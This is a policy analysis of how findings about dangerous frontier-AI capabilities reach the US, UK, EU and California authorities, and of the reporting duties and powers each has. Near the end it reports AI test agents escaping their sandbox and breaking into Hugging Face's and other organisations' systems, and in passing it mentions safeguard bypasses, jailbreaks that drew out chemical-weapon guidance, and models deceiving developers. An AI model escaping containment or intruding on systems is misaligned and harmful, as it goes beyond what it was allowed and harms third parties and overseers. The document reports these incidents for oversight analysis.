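When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, it warned US officials and gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that the NSA was testing Mythos by 22 April, even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a quarrel over safeguards. Anthropic restricted the model before any government had publicly confirmed its claims. Since the company was limiting its own unreleased product, a mistake would mostly have harmed Anthropic and the defenders who had to wait. The order of 12 June showed that the early warning had not produced lasting trust.

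Astra's timeline is better documented. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on Friday 7 August, describes tests from the previous few days and a conclusion reached "last night". The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model's hacking abilities before release. A White House official quoted in Mint's *Why is OpenAI slowing down the release of its new Astra* confirmed that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the model.

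OpenAI was quick, but it told the public almost as soon as it told the government. If the company briefed officials after reaching its conclusion, they knew at most about a day before the public did. O'Brien and colleagues would have kept the news private for longer, because spies can also learn from an announcement which company to steal from. But a public statement is hard to take back, and this one allowed outsiders to ask what OpenAI was doing about the danger.

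By 1 September OpenAI had gathered more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the definition of Critical when it had the right tools and access. The company gave the full cyber abilities only to a small group of "alpha testers", which included the US government, according to Fortune (2026). Everyone else would get a version with stronger safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

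Fortune also notes that OpenAI regards selling AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. That complicates the government's role as a tester, because it is also a potential customer. In April, OpenAI briefed US agencies and allied governments on an earlier cyber model, partly to get the allies vetted and signed up to use it. Officials learn a good deal from using a model, but a product briefing shows them what the seller wants them to see. For a proper submission, they would also need the results that worried the company and the freedom to choose their own tests.

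OpenAI's notice to Australia took much longer. On 10 September 2026, the company reported access that had taken place 12 weeks earlier, on 18 June. It had learned of the access in August, after more than half of that time had passed. A deadline that runs from discovery would have shortened only the remaining weeks, so the larger reduction in delay would have to come from better monitoring.

### Finders outside the developer

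Outside evaluators often see the strongest evidence, but they work under contract. If the tester at the security firm went straight to a government, the developer could sue for breach of confidentiality and would probably never hire the firm again. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2024 that evaluators and developers had no clear way to settle disagreements about how serious a finding was. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests unreleased models for several developers, writes with Barton-Cooper that companies listen, but dispute the severity of findings and decide for themselves when to fix them. None of the 12 developers that Stelling and colleagues assessed promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

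The best time to solve this problem is before testing begins. A contract can keep prompts and harmful outputs confidential but still let the evaluator show them to a named oversight body. Without such a clause, the evaluator should first press the developer to submit the evidence, and get legal advice before submitting it without the developer's consent.

Independent researchers have no contract, but they may also have no one to report to. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak with screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but a researcher must be accepted into the programme and sign a confidentiality agreement, which may take away their right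 to warn a government. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit without signing an agreement, report the same jailbreak to other affected companies, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like other developers to copy it. Both work in this field and would benefit from better terms and bounties, but their complaints about confidentiality are based on public rules.

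The law creates other risks. Trying to extract harmful answers usually breaks a developer's terms of use, and the legal protection that companies offer to people who report ordinary software flaws often excludes jailbreaks. If a model works out classified nuclear information, the person who prompted it might commit an offence under US secrecy law just by receiving the answer. Someone might have to make an illegal drug to prove that a recipe for it works. Hersman adds that passing on findings about weapons can violate export controls, which makes staying silent safer even for a large company. A finder in any of these situations should first describe the problem in general terms and ask the oversight body how to send the rest.

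Employees know the most, but they may also have the most to lose by submitting evidence. In 2024 O'Brien and colleagues wrote that neither employees nor contracted evaluators of AI companies had whistleblower protection in the United States, although many had signed confidentiality agreements. California's SB 53 has since protected some employees of large developers. Company policies vary widely. Anthropic promised anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and a route to the board, and xAI's policy protected staff who warned government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI's whistleblower policy did not rule out retaliation. Most of these promises protect people who report that the company has broken its own rules, so they may not cover an employee who believes the company is following rules that are too weak.

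Rivals have the clearest motive to exaggerate because they profit when a competitor's model is restricted. They are also among the few organisations with the skill and computing power to find a hidden capability. Amazon was an unusual case because it was Anthropic's competitor, investor and partner. An oversight body should accept evidence from rivals but ask them to run the same test on their own best model and submit that result too. If both models show the capability, the finding may still matter, but it is no longer a reason to single out the competitor.

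### Whether a duty to report discourages testing

Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a company required to report dangerous results can avoid the duty by not looking for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a similar problem with liability. Legal scholars have warned that a written record of a risk could later help someone prove negligence, so a company may prefer to leave a jailbreak report unanswered. The incentive is clear in both cases, though neither work gives figures on how often companies act on it.

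The strength of a company's incentive to avoid testing for dangerous capabilities depends on what triggers the duty to report. If the company must report only when a model has crossed a threshold, it can avoid reporting by not testing. If it must report whenever it cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, it has to report when it skips the tests. The second rule gives the company a reason to test, provided something other than its own danger tests starts the process. Strong scores on general programming or biology benchmarks could start it, because developers want to publish those anyway.

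Regulators can also require developers to run the tests. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 developers on their commitments to test at regular intervals, and seven scored 10% or less. Such a rule is workable, however, because Anthropic had already tied its tests to both elapsed time and increases in computing power, and the South Korean company Naver had promised to test every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. A developer could still test on schedule with little effort, but that is riskier for the developer if an outside body can run its own tests, because it may find what the developer missed.

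Kolt and colleagues suggest a *safe harbour*, a rule that protects companies from liability for taking part in the reporting system. This would remove one reason for companies to stay silent. A company should not face a lawsuit merely because it handed over a worrying result. But if it then releases the model without adequate safeguards and someone gets hurt, having filed a report should not excuse it.

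Developers have commercial reasons to measure some dangerous capabilities. OpenAI wants to sell its models to people who defend networks, so it needs to know how well the models can break into them. There is no such market for help with building biological weapons, and testing for that ability costs money and can only reveal a problem. A legal duty to test would therefore be most useful for biological and chemical weapons, where companies have the least commercial reason to test.

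## Voluntary channels to the US and UK governments

A finder submitting evidence needs a recipient that can use it. In the United States and Britain, the obvious recipients are government bodies, which developers mostly deal with voluntarily.

### What makes a recipient competent

The recipient needs technical staff who can rerun the finder's test. Otherwise it can only choose between conflicting accounts, such as Amazon's and Anthropic's in June. The staff also need computers that are isolated from the internet and have enough processing power to run a frontier model many times. Some biological and nuclear findings also require security clearances and rooms approved for classified material.

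The recipient should be independent of the developer, which is hard even for professional auditors, because they want the developer to invite them back. Rif Saurous of the testing non-profit METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The recipient should also be independent of the people who would use the capability. An intelligence agency can gain a great deal from a model that breaks into networks, so it has a stake in what happens to the model.

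The recipient also needs either legal powers of its own or a quick route to a minister or regulator who has them. It must last, because a finder may have new results six months later, and those are more useful to people who remember the old ones. Even a well-established body can be unavailable when it is needed, as UK AISI was for its riskiest cyber tests between August and about October 2026.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

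President Trump signed the order behind the current US arrangement ten days before Anthropic suspended Fable 5. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) is an unofficial copy of its full text.

The order requires several agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking how well AI models can hack. The agencies use this process to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

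A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". These organisations receive the model early so that they can secure their own systems, and the developer and the government choose them together.

The government's access window ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public can use it, though news reports often describe the window as 30 days before release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that gives the government access for two days has still participated under the order's terms.

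| Body | Role under the order |
|---|---|
| Treasury | Leads the software vulnerability clearinghouse and helps design the benchmarks and the voluntary framework |
| NSA | Designates covered frontier models, helps design the benchmarks and framework, and advises on the clearinghouse |
| CISA, the civilian cyber agency | Helps design the benchmarks and framework, advises on the clearinghouse, and helps agencies and infrastructure operators get AI security tools |
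| Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House | Advises on the benchmarks, framework, designations and clearinghouse |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body | Advises on the benchmarks and framework |

The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms that they are real, and organises the distribution of patches. It sounds similar to the central office that O'Brien and colleagues proposed, but the two have different jobs. If Mythos found a hole in a web browser, the clearinghouse would be the place to report it. The order gives the clearinghouse no role in judging Mythos itself, so it would not have been an obvious destination for Amazon's report about Fable 5 even if it had been running in June.

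The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so this part of the order doesn't help a developer that finds its model can help design a pathogen. The framework is also open only to developers, which excludes outside testers, employees and rivals. The tester with the simulated network would have to persuade the developer to submit the evidence.

Trump's order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot use the order to challenge the decision. But the order leaves agencies' other legal powers intact, including the export controls that Commerce used against Anthropic.

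### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI offers developers another route, and its remit extends beyond hacking to national security and public safety in general. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI says it has renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

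The agreements allow testing before and after release. Developers may also supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, as Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes. This lets CAISI collect pre-mitigation results itself.

Hadas Gold reported in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. That total doesn't indicate how thorough the tests were or whether any of them changed a launch. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told CNN that CAISI had far fewer staff and much less computing power than the companies whose models it tests.

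Its position has since weakened. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that receiving and sorting reports alone would cost $8 million, and CAISI also has to run tests. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the administration now calls AI "super intelligence".

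CAISI has also stopped publishing its evaluations, and two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff will alter or bury findings that displease the industry. Others think that being closer to the President could bring the centre more money and attention, and both could happen. For a finder, the loss of publication is the more serious problem, because a published result would let outsiders see whether anyone had softened the conclusion.

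### The framework that nobody outside has seen

The agencies finished the voluntary framework on time. In early August, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. The White House still didn't release it. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results or say whether one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did disclose that the company had submitted Astra, and he called the process "productive".

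Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It sued on 1 September, calling the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). Two weeks later the government produced 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. Marcus (2026) learned little from them except that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the discussion (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

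Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four things: the framework, the terms on which companies join the clearinghouse, the list of trusted partners, and the legal authority for all of this. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. The index it had to provide confirms that the framework exists. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes an entry for a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy in September. As far as public reporting shows, the government had still not published the framework by early December.

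The government cited exemptions for classified information, information that another statute keeps secret, and privileged internal communications such as drafts and legal advice. The claim that the framework contains classified information is hard to reconcile with what Constantin reported in August. Both could be true if the seven pages include a classified threshold, but officials could then black out the threshold and release the rest. They told Protect Democracy that they could not release any part of any record. The exemption for internal communications also seems ill-suited to a finished document that companies are supposed to follow.

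### UK AISI and the dispute over who tests first

UK AISI does much the same work as CAISI with about eight times the funding. Developers have given it access to models before release since 2023, also voluntarily. Its results reach ministers quickly, as those from the November tests of GPT-6.2 Astra did, and it still publishes many of its findings.

In September 2026, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior US official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Politico's other source was a person familiar with the matter,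 and the White House did not immediately comment.

Anthropic seems to have complied. It had not given UK AISI its new Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to some US organisations. enikos.gr's Greek summary of Politico's story, *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, quotes Anthropic's launch post as saying the company was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's report, and OpenAI didn't immediately respond.

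The British replies were mild. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had already acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model, but said it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release and still had early access to some of the most capable models. A government spokesperson said that the risks cross borders and that Britain would keep working with the United States. In November the institute also tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch. Public accounts don't show whether American agencies had finished with that model or OpenAI did not wait for them.

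The request may follow from the June order, whose 30-day window runs before a developer releases a model to *other* trusted partners. If the US government counts UK AISI as one of those partners, the order's terms would put the UK after the US in receiving the model.

A short head start for the United States is defensible. If a new model can find holes in American government systems, it makes sense to patch them before more people get the model. But each day of US review may leave UK AISI one less day to test, unless the developer delays its launch. The loss is greater because CAISI no longer publishes its results. Without UK AISI's tests, the public would have much less information about what Astra can do from sources other than its developer and the evaluators that developer chose. As a simple compromise, both institutes could test at the same time, with the UK agreeing not to pass on any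 flaws it finds in American systems until operators have fixed them.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out the four commitments in the one-page document. Each company promises internal controls that monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and chemical weapons, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to receive reports from both the team and the auditor.

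None of these commitments involves sending evidence to the government. An auditor who finds that a model can help build a chemical weapon tells the board committee, and the company decides what to do next. The company also hires the auditor, which creates the soft pressure that Saurous described.

The accord is voluntary but may still have some legal effect. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) observes that such commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. If someone sued a developer for negligence, its lack of an external auditor might then count against it.

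CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same date, they are to announce their process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. The report relies on a White House statement, and none of the deadlines had arrived when the White House issued it.

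Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the defence department and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The force adopted its charter on 15 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Ashley Gold, 2026) describes this as the start of a 120-day window, so the force's findings are due around 12 February 2027. The force has also commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, so biology may get more attention than it did in the June order.

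*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael is building a system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. According to press reports summarised by the Hindustan Times, the charter proposes studying whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards. Clayton has said that mandatory reporting is under consideration. To illustrate why, he cited Anthropic test agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026).

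The task force sometimes speaks as if the duty already existed. In October it told Axios that reporting and fixing incidents was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that Axios's report mentioned no penalty or way to monitor compliance. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that on 12 November Michael was still describing progress towards national reporting standards.

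Even a binding duty of this kind would miss much of the evidence an oversight body should see before anything goes wrong. It would cover Amazon's bypass of Fable 5, at least once Anthropic knew about it. It probably would not cover OpenAI's August warning about Astra, which came from ordinary testing that involved no break-in or bypassed safeguard. OpenAI told the government voluntarily, but a law meant to catch developers that wouldn't needs to cover test results as well as incidents.

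### Whether voluntary and secret channels are good enough

Defenders of the arrangement can point to its speed. The agencies wrote the framework within 60 days of the order, and they can change their tests as models improve without asking Congress. Defenders also argue that companies talk more freely to a partner than to a regulator. Clayton wants a dialogue that is "candid and comprehensive" but does not hold developers back. Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective if companies collaborate with the government and others. Keeping the tests secret also has a practical use. A developer that knew the exact benchmark questions could train a model to do badly on them, and a hostile state could learn from them what American agencies worry about.

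The most obvious objection is that a company can refuse, and the company with the most to hide has the most reason to. The framework then covers the developers that were likely to cooperate anyway. Kupor seems to recognise the problem. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* quotes him as saying in October that the government would not "sit around and wait" for companies to report on their own work, but he did not announce a power to make them hand over a model.

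A developer can decline to take part, but refusing may be riskier than it appears from the order, because the developer can't be sure that officials will leave it alone afterwards. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in June that companies could come to feel they were expected to join the voluntary arrangements, depending on details the agencies had yet to settle. Commerce's action against Fable 5 that month makes the warning somewhat more credible.

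This uncertainty undermines the argument from candour. Ropes & Gray point out that because the criteria are classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model meets them. Outsiders also can't find out what happens if it does. A company in this position has good reason to share its reassuring results first and have its lawyers review the rest. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, told Marcus that secret terms and criteria also invite corruption and avoidable mistakes. She represents one side, but nobody outside government can check whether officials apply the same threshold to companies the President likes and companies he doesn't.

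There are good reasons to keep test questions, attack methods and perhaps the exact threshold secret, but not the rest of the procedure. The government could publish who receives a submission, how long the review lasts, who sees the result, what a designation leads to and how a developer can dispute it without helping an attacker. Developers would then know what they were agreeing to, and an outside finder could at least see where the evidence would go.

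Legal protection for sharing information is also uncertain. Ropes & Gray note that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may shield companies that give the clearinghouse information about vulnerabilities, but that law was due to expire in December 2026. They also warn that foreign developers may hesitate to give models to an American signals intelligence agency, and that their governments may object.

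The NSA's role is the hardest problem, because the agency is both well qualified to judge a hacking model and likely to want one. It breaks into foreign networks, and it was testing Mythos by April. It therefore has an incentive to keep a dangerous model available, or to restrict it to a small group that includes the NSA. The order also directs CISA to help other agencies obtain covered models. Its access provisions mention limits on how the government may use a model it receives, but any such limits would presumably be in the unpublished framework. Clayton's position doesn't resolve this conflict, because the Director of National Intelligence also oversees the NSA.

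Excluding the NSA would waste its knowledge of what skilled attackers can already do, which an assessor needs as a baseline. It would be better to have the NSA advise and a body that doesn't use hacking tools write the assessment, with the NSA's disagreements attached. CAISI could write it, but would need a permanent director and much more than $10 million a year.

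## Reporting duties and powers in EU and US state law

Unlike the voluntary American and British arrangements, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report certain information to a government. The EU can also demand access to a model and have it taken off the market. But a launch or an accident triggers most of the reporting duties, so an oversight body may learn of a worrying laboratory result late or not at all.

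### How a case would move through the EU AI Act

The Act places its strictest duties on providers of *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting that condition or of learning that it will. Developers plan their training runs in advance, so the notification can arrive months before a launch. The provider only has to show that the model meets the condition and need not include results of dangerous-capability tests. It may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must substantiate this. The Commission can also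 designate a model as posing systemic risk itself, and the provider must then wait six months before requesting a reassessment.

Article 55, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, imposes duties that continue after notification. The provider must test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and document the tests. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Under Article 55, the provider must therefore document a dangerous test result, but it has to send a report unprompted only for a serious incident.

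Besides the developer, the Commission's scientific panel of 60 independent experts can start the process. *Article 90* allows the panel to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons, and it may include information the panel gathered on its own initiative. An outside tester could therefore try to interest the panel in a finding, although the article gives outsiders no right to an answer.

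Under Article 91, the AI Office can then request the documentation that providers must keep, including records of their adversarial tests, and anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. If the documents are not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting the board of member states' representatives. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an API (a connection that lets outside software use the model) or by other technical means, including source code. CAISI and UK AISI lack this power and test only the models that developers agree to give them access to.

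Article 93 lets the Commission intervene by requesting that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may open a *structured dialogue* with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. In the dispute over Claude Fable 5, this procedure could have made a promise to fix the classifier enforceable while the model stayed on sale.

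Read literally, Article 93 requires less evidence for the most drastic measure, a recall, than for a milder one. The Commission can request risk reduction only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". The clause on restriction and recall doesn't repeat that condition, so the only express test is that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". On this reading, the Commission could ask for a recall in an emergency before it had evaluated the model. A court might well require more, and a careful Commission would evaluate the model first whenever time allowed.

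Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a measure requested under Article 93, breaks the Act's rules, fails to supply information or supplies misleading information, or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must present its preliminary findings and hear the provider before it imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

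Under Article 55, the confidentiality rules in Article 78 cover everything a provider submits under that article, including trade secrets. According to the Commission's text of *Recital 167*, the purposes of these rules include protecting business information, public and national security, and classified material. A developer therefore has a legal basis for objecting if officials leak its file. This offers some reassurance about commercial secrets, but a fine or lawsuit after a leak would not make an attack method secret again.

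### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 sets few deadlines and doesn't specify how to test. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of this detail. Developers sign it voluntarily and can use it to demonstrate compliance. Those that don't sign have to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

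The Code's safety and security chapter requires the developer to write a *model report* for each model with systemic risk, describing the model, its evaluations and its safeguards, and explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office must normally have the report by the time the model goes on the EU market. A developer acting in good faith may send the full version up to 15 business days later if it supplies a shorter interim report in the meantime. The model report is the closest equivalent in EU practice to a submission of dangerous-capability evidence, but the AI Office may receive it on launch day, and the Code doesn't require the developer to wait for a reply.

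In addition to running their own tests, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer searched early and couldn't find a suitable evaluator. The requirement should produce evidence the developer did not create, although the developer still chooses the evaluator.

For serious incidents, the Code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines. A signatory has two days to send a first report after learning that its model was involved in serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of the model's weights), 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It then sends further reports until it has resolved the incident. The five-day rule is the most useful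 for catching danger early, because thieves may have the weights for some time before they hurt anyone.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the preferred first step, with formal powers reserved for when these are not enough. On 3 August, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a confidential tool that people working with providers can use to report possible violations. A contracted tester could perhaps use it, but finding a dangerous capability does not show that anyone has broken the Act.

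The AI Office soon used its formal powers, sending its first requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which must be too late because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. More than 30 companies received letters about copyright and their training data. Another set of letters concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients of that set, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

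Mätzler notes that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a simple request about some AI systems and risks a fine only if it gives a misleading answer. The wording for general-purpose models is stricter. Under Article 91, the provider "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if it does not, so a developer that ignored a letter because of its title could be fined.

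In October, the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks that their models had carried out during testing. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* describes how, in July, an OpenAI agent found an unknown flaw in software connecting its test environment to outside packages. The agent reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had entered the systems of three other organisations.

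These cases raise the question of whether the Act applies to a model that is not yet on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* reads Article 2(8) as excluding the same activities from the Act altogether. Hardwareluxx adds that this exclusion does not cover tests under real-world conditions. The Commission could therefore argue that the Act applies, although OpenAI and Anthropic had meant their tests to be isolated.

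The Commission can also point to Article 55, which covers systemic risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. Article 52 requires notification as soon as a provider knows that a model will meet the threshold, and the Commission takes this to include models still in development. It is hard to see why a provider should have to announce an unfinished model if the Act does not apply to it. Still, a duty to announce a model is much narrower than a duty to report every alarming test.

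Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would become applicable if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The Commission cannot settle the dispute because only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, as the Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges.

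The official's position may be a sensible reading of a difficult text, but it is poorly suited to preventing harm because the AI Office would gain its powers only when the containment failed. It would have no power to ask beforehand whether the containment was good enough.

By early December the Commission had not announced any breach or fine. According to the Greek news site newsit.gr, Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal investigations of both companies to open in December or January, and thought the Commission might treat the attacks as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A spokesperson said that the Commission had sent only requests for information and was assessing the answers. There is no public sign that it has evaluated a model under Article 92 or requested a restriction under Article 93, so nobody knows how fast those procedures would run in an emergency.

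### California's SB 53

California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in 2025. Reports under the law go to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster-response agency. The law mainly covers *catastrophic risk*, which the California Assembly's analysis of the bill summarises as a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

California requires frontier developers to report *critical safety incidents*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists four kinds: tampering with a model that causes serious harm, a catastrophic risk that materialises, loss of control that leads to injury or major damage, and a model that deceives its developer to evade safeguards. Only the last can occur without anyone suffering harm. Such deception counts only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and the statute does not require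 developers to report deception that occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

The 15-day deadline runs from discovery. In cases of imminent danger, a report must go to an appropriate authority, which could be the police, within 24 hours. This shorter deadline can apply before anyone is harmed, unlike the EU's ten-day deadline for reporting a death. But it covers only events that qualify as critical safety incidents, so an alarming test result alone does not trigger it.

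The codified text, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires an incident report to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. These requirements do not include logs, prompts or the model itself, so OES would know that something had happened but could not check the developer's explanation from the report alone. Members of the public can use the same reporting mechanism, so an outsider can also report a finding to OES if it meets the definition of an incident.

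SB 53 also covers models that a developer uses only inside the company, for example to write code or run experiments. Large frontier developers must send OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from such use. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* gives the interval as three months, and the statute lets a developer propose another reasonable schedule. This is the part of the law most likely to reveal a dangerous capability before release. However, the developer summarizes its own assessment, and three months is a long time when the first warning can come less than four weeks before launch, as it did with GPT-6 Astra.

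The law exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, and the internal-use summaries are confidential. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the attorney general or OES may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but should consider trade secrets and public safety. Sharing with federal agencies matters because OES would probably need CAISI or a national laboratory to judge a claim about a pathogen.

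The state has little power to act on what it learns. Brookings notes that the attorney general can pursue civil penalties, which the statute caps at $1 million per violation. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum fine would be €300 million. Unlike the European Commission, the state has no power under SB 53 to demand access to a model or request a recall. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) notes that an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required third-party safety determinations and a means of shutting models down. The governor vetoed that bill, and SB 53 kept its concern with catastrophic risk but dropped those requirements.

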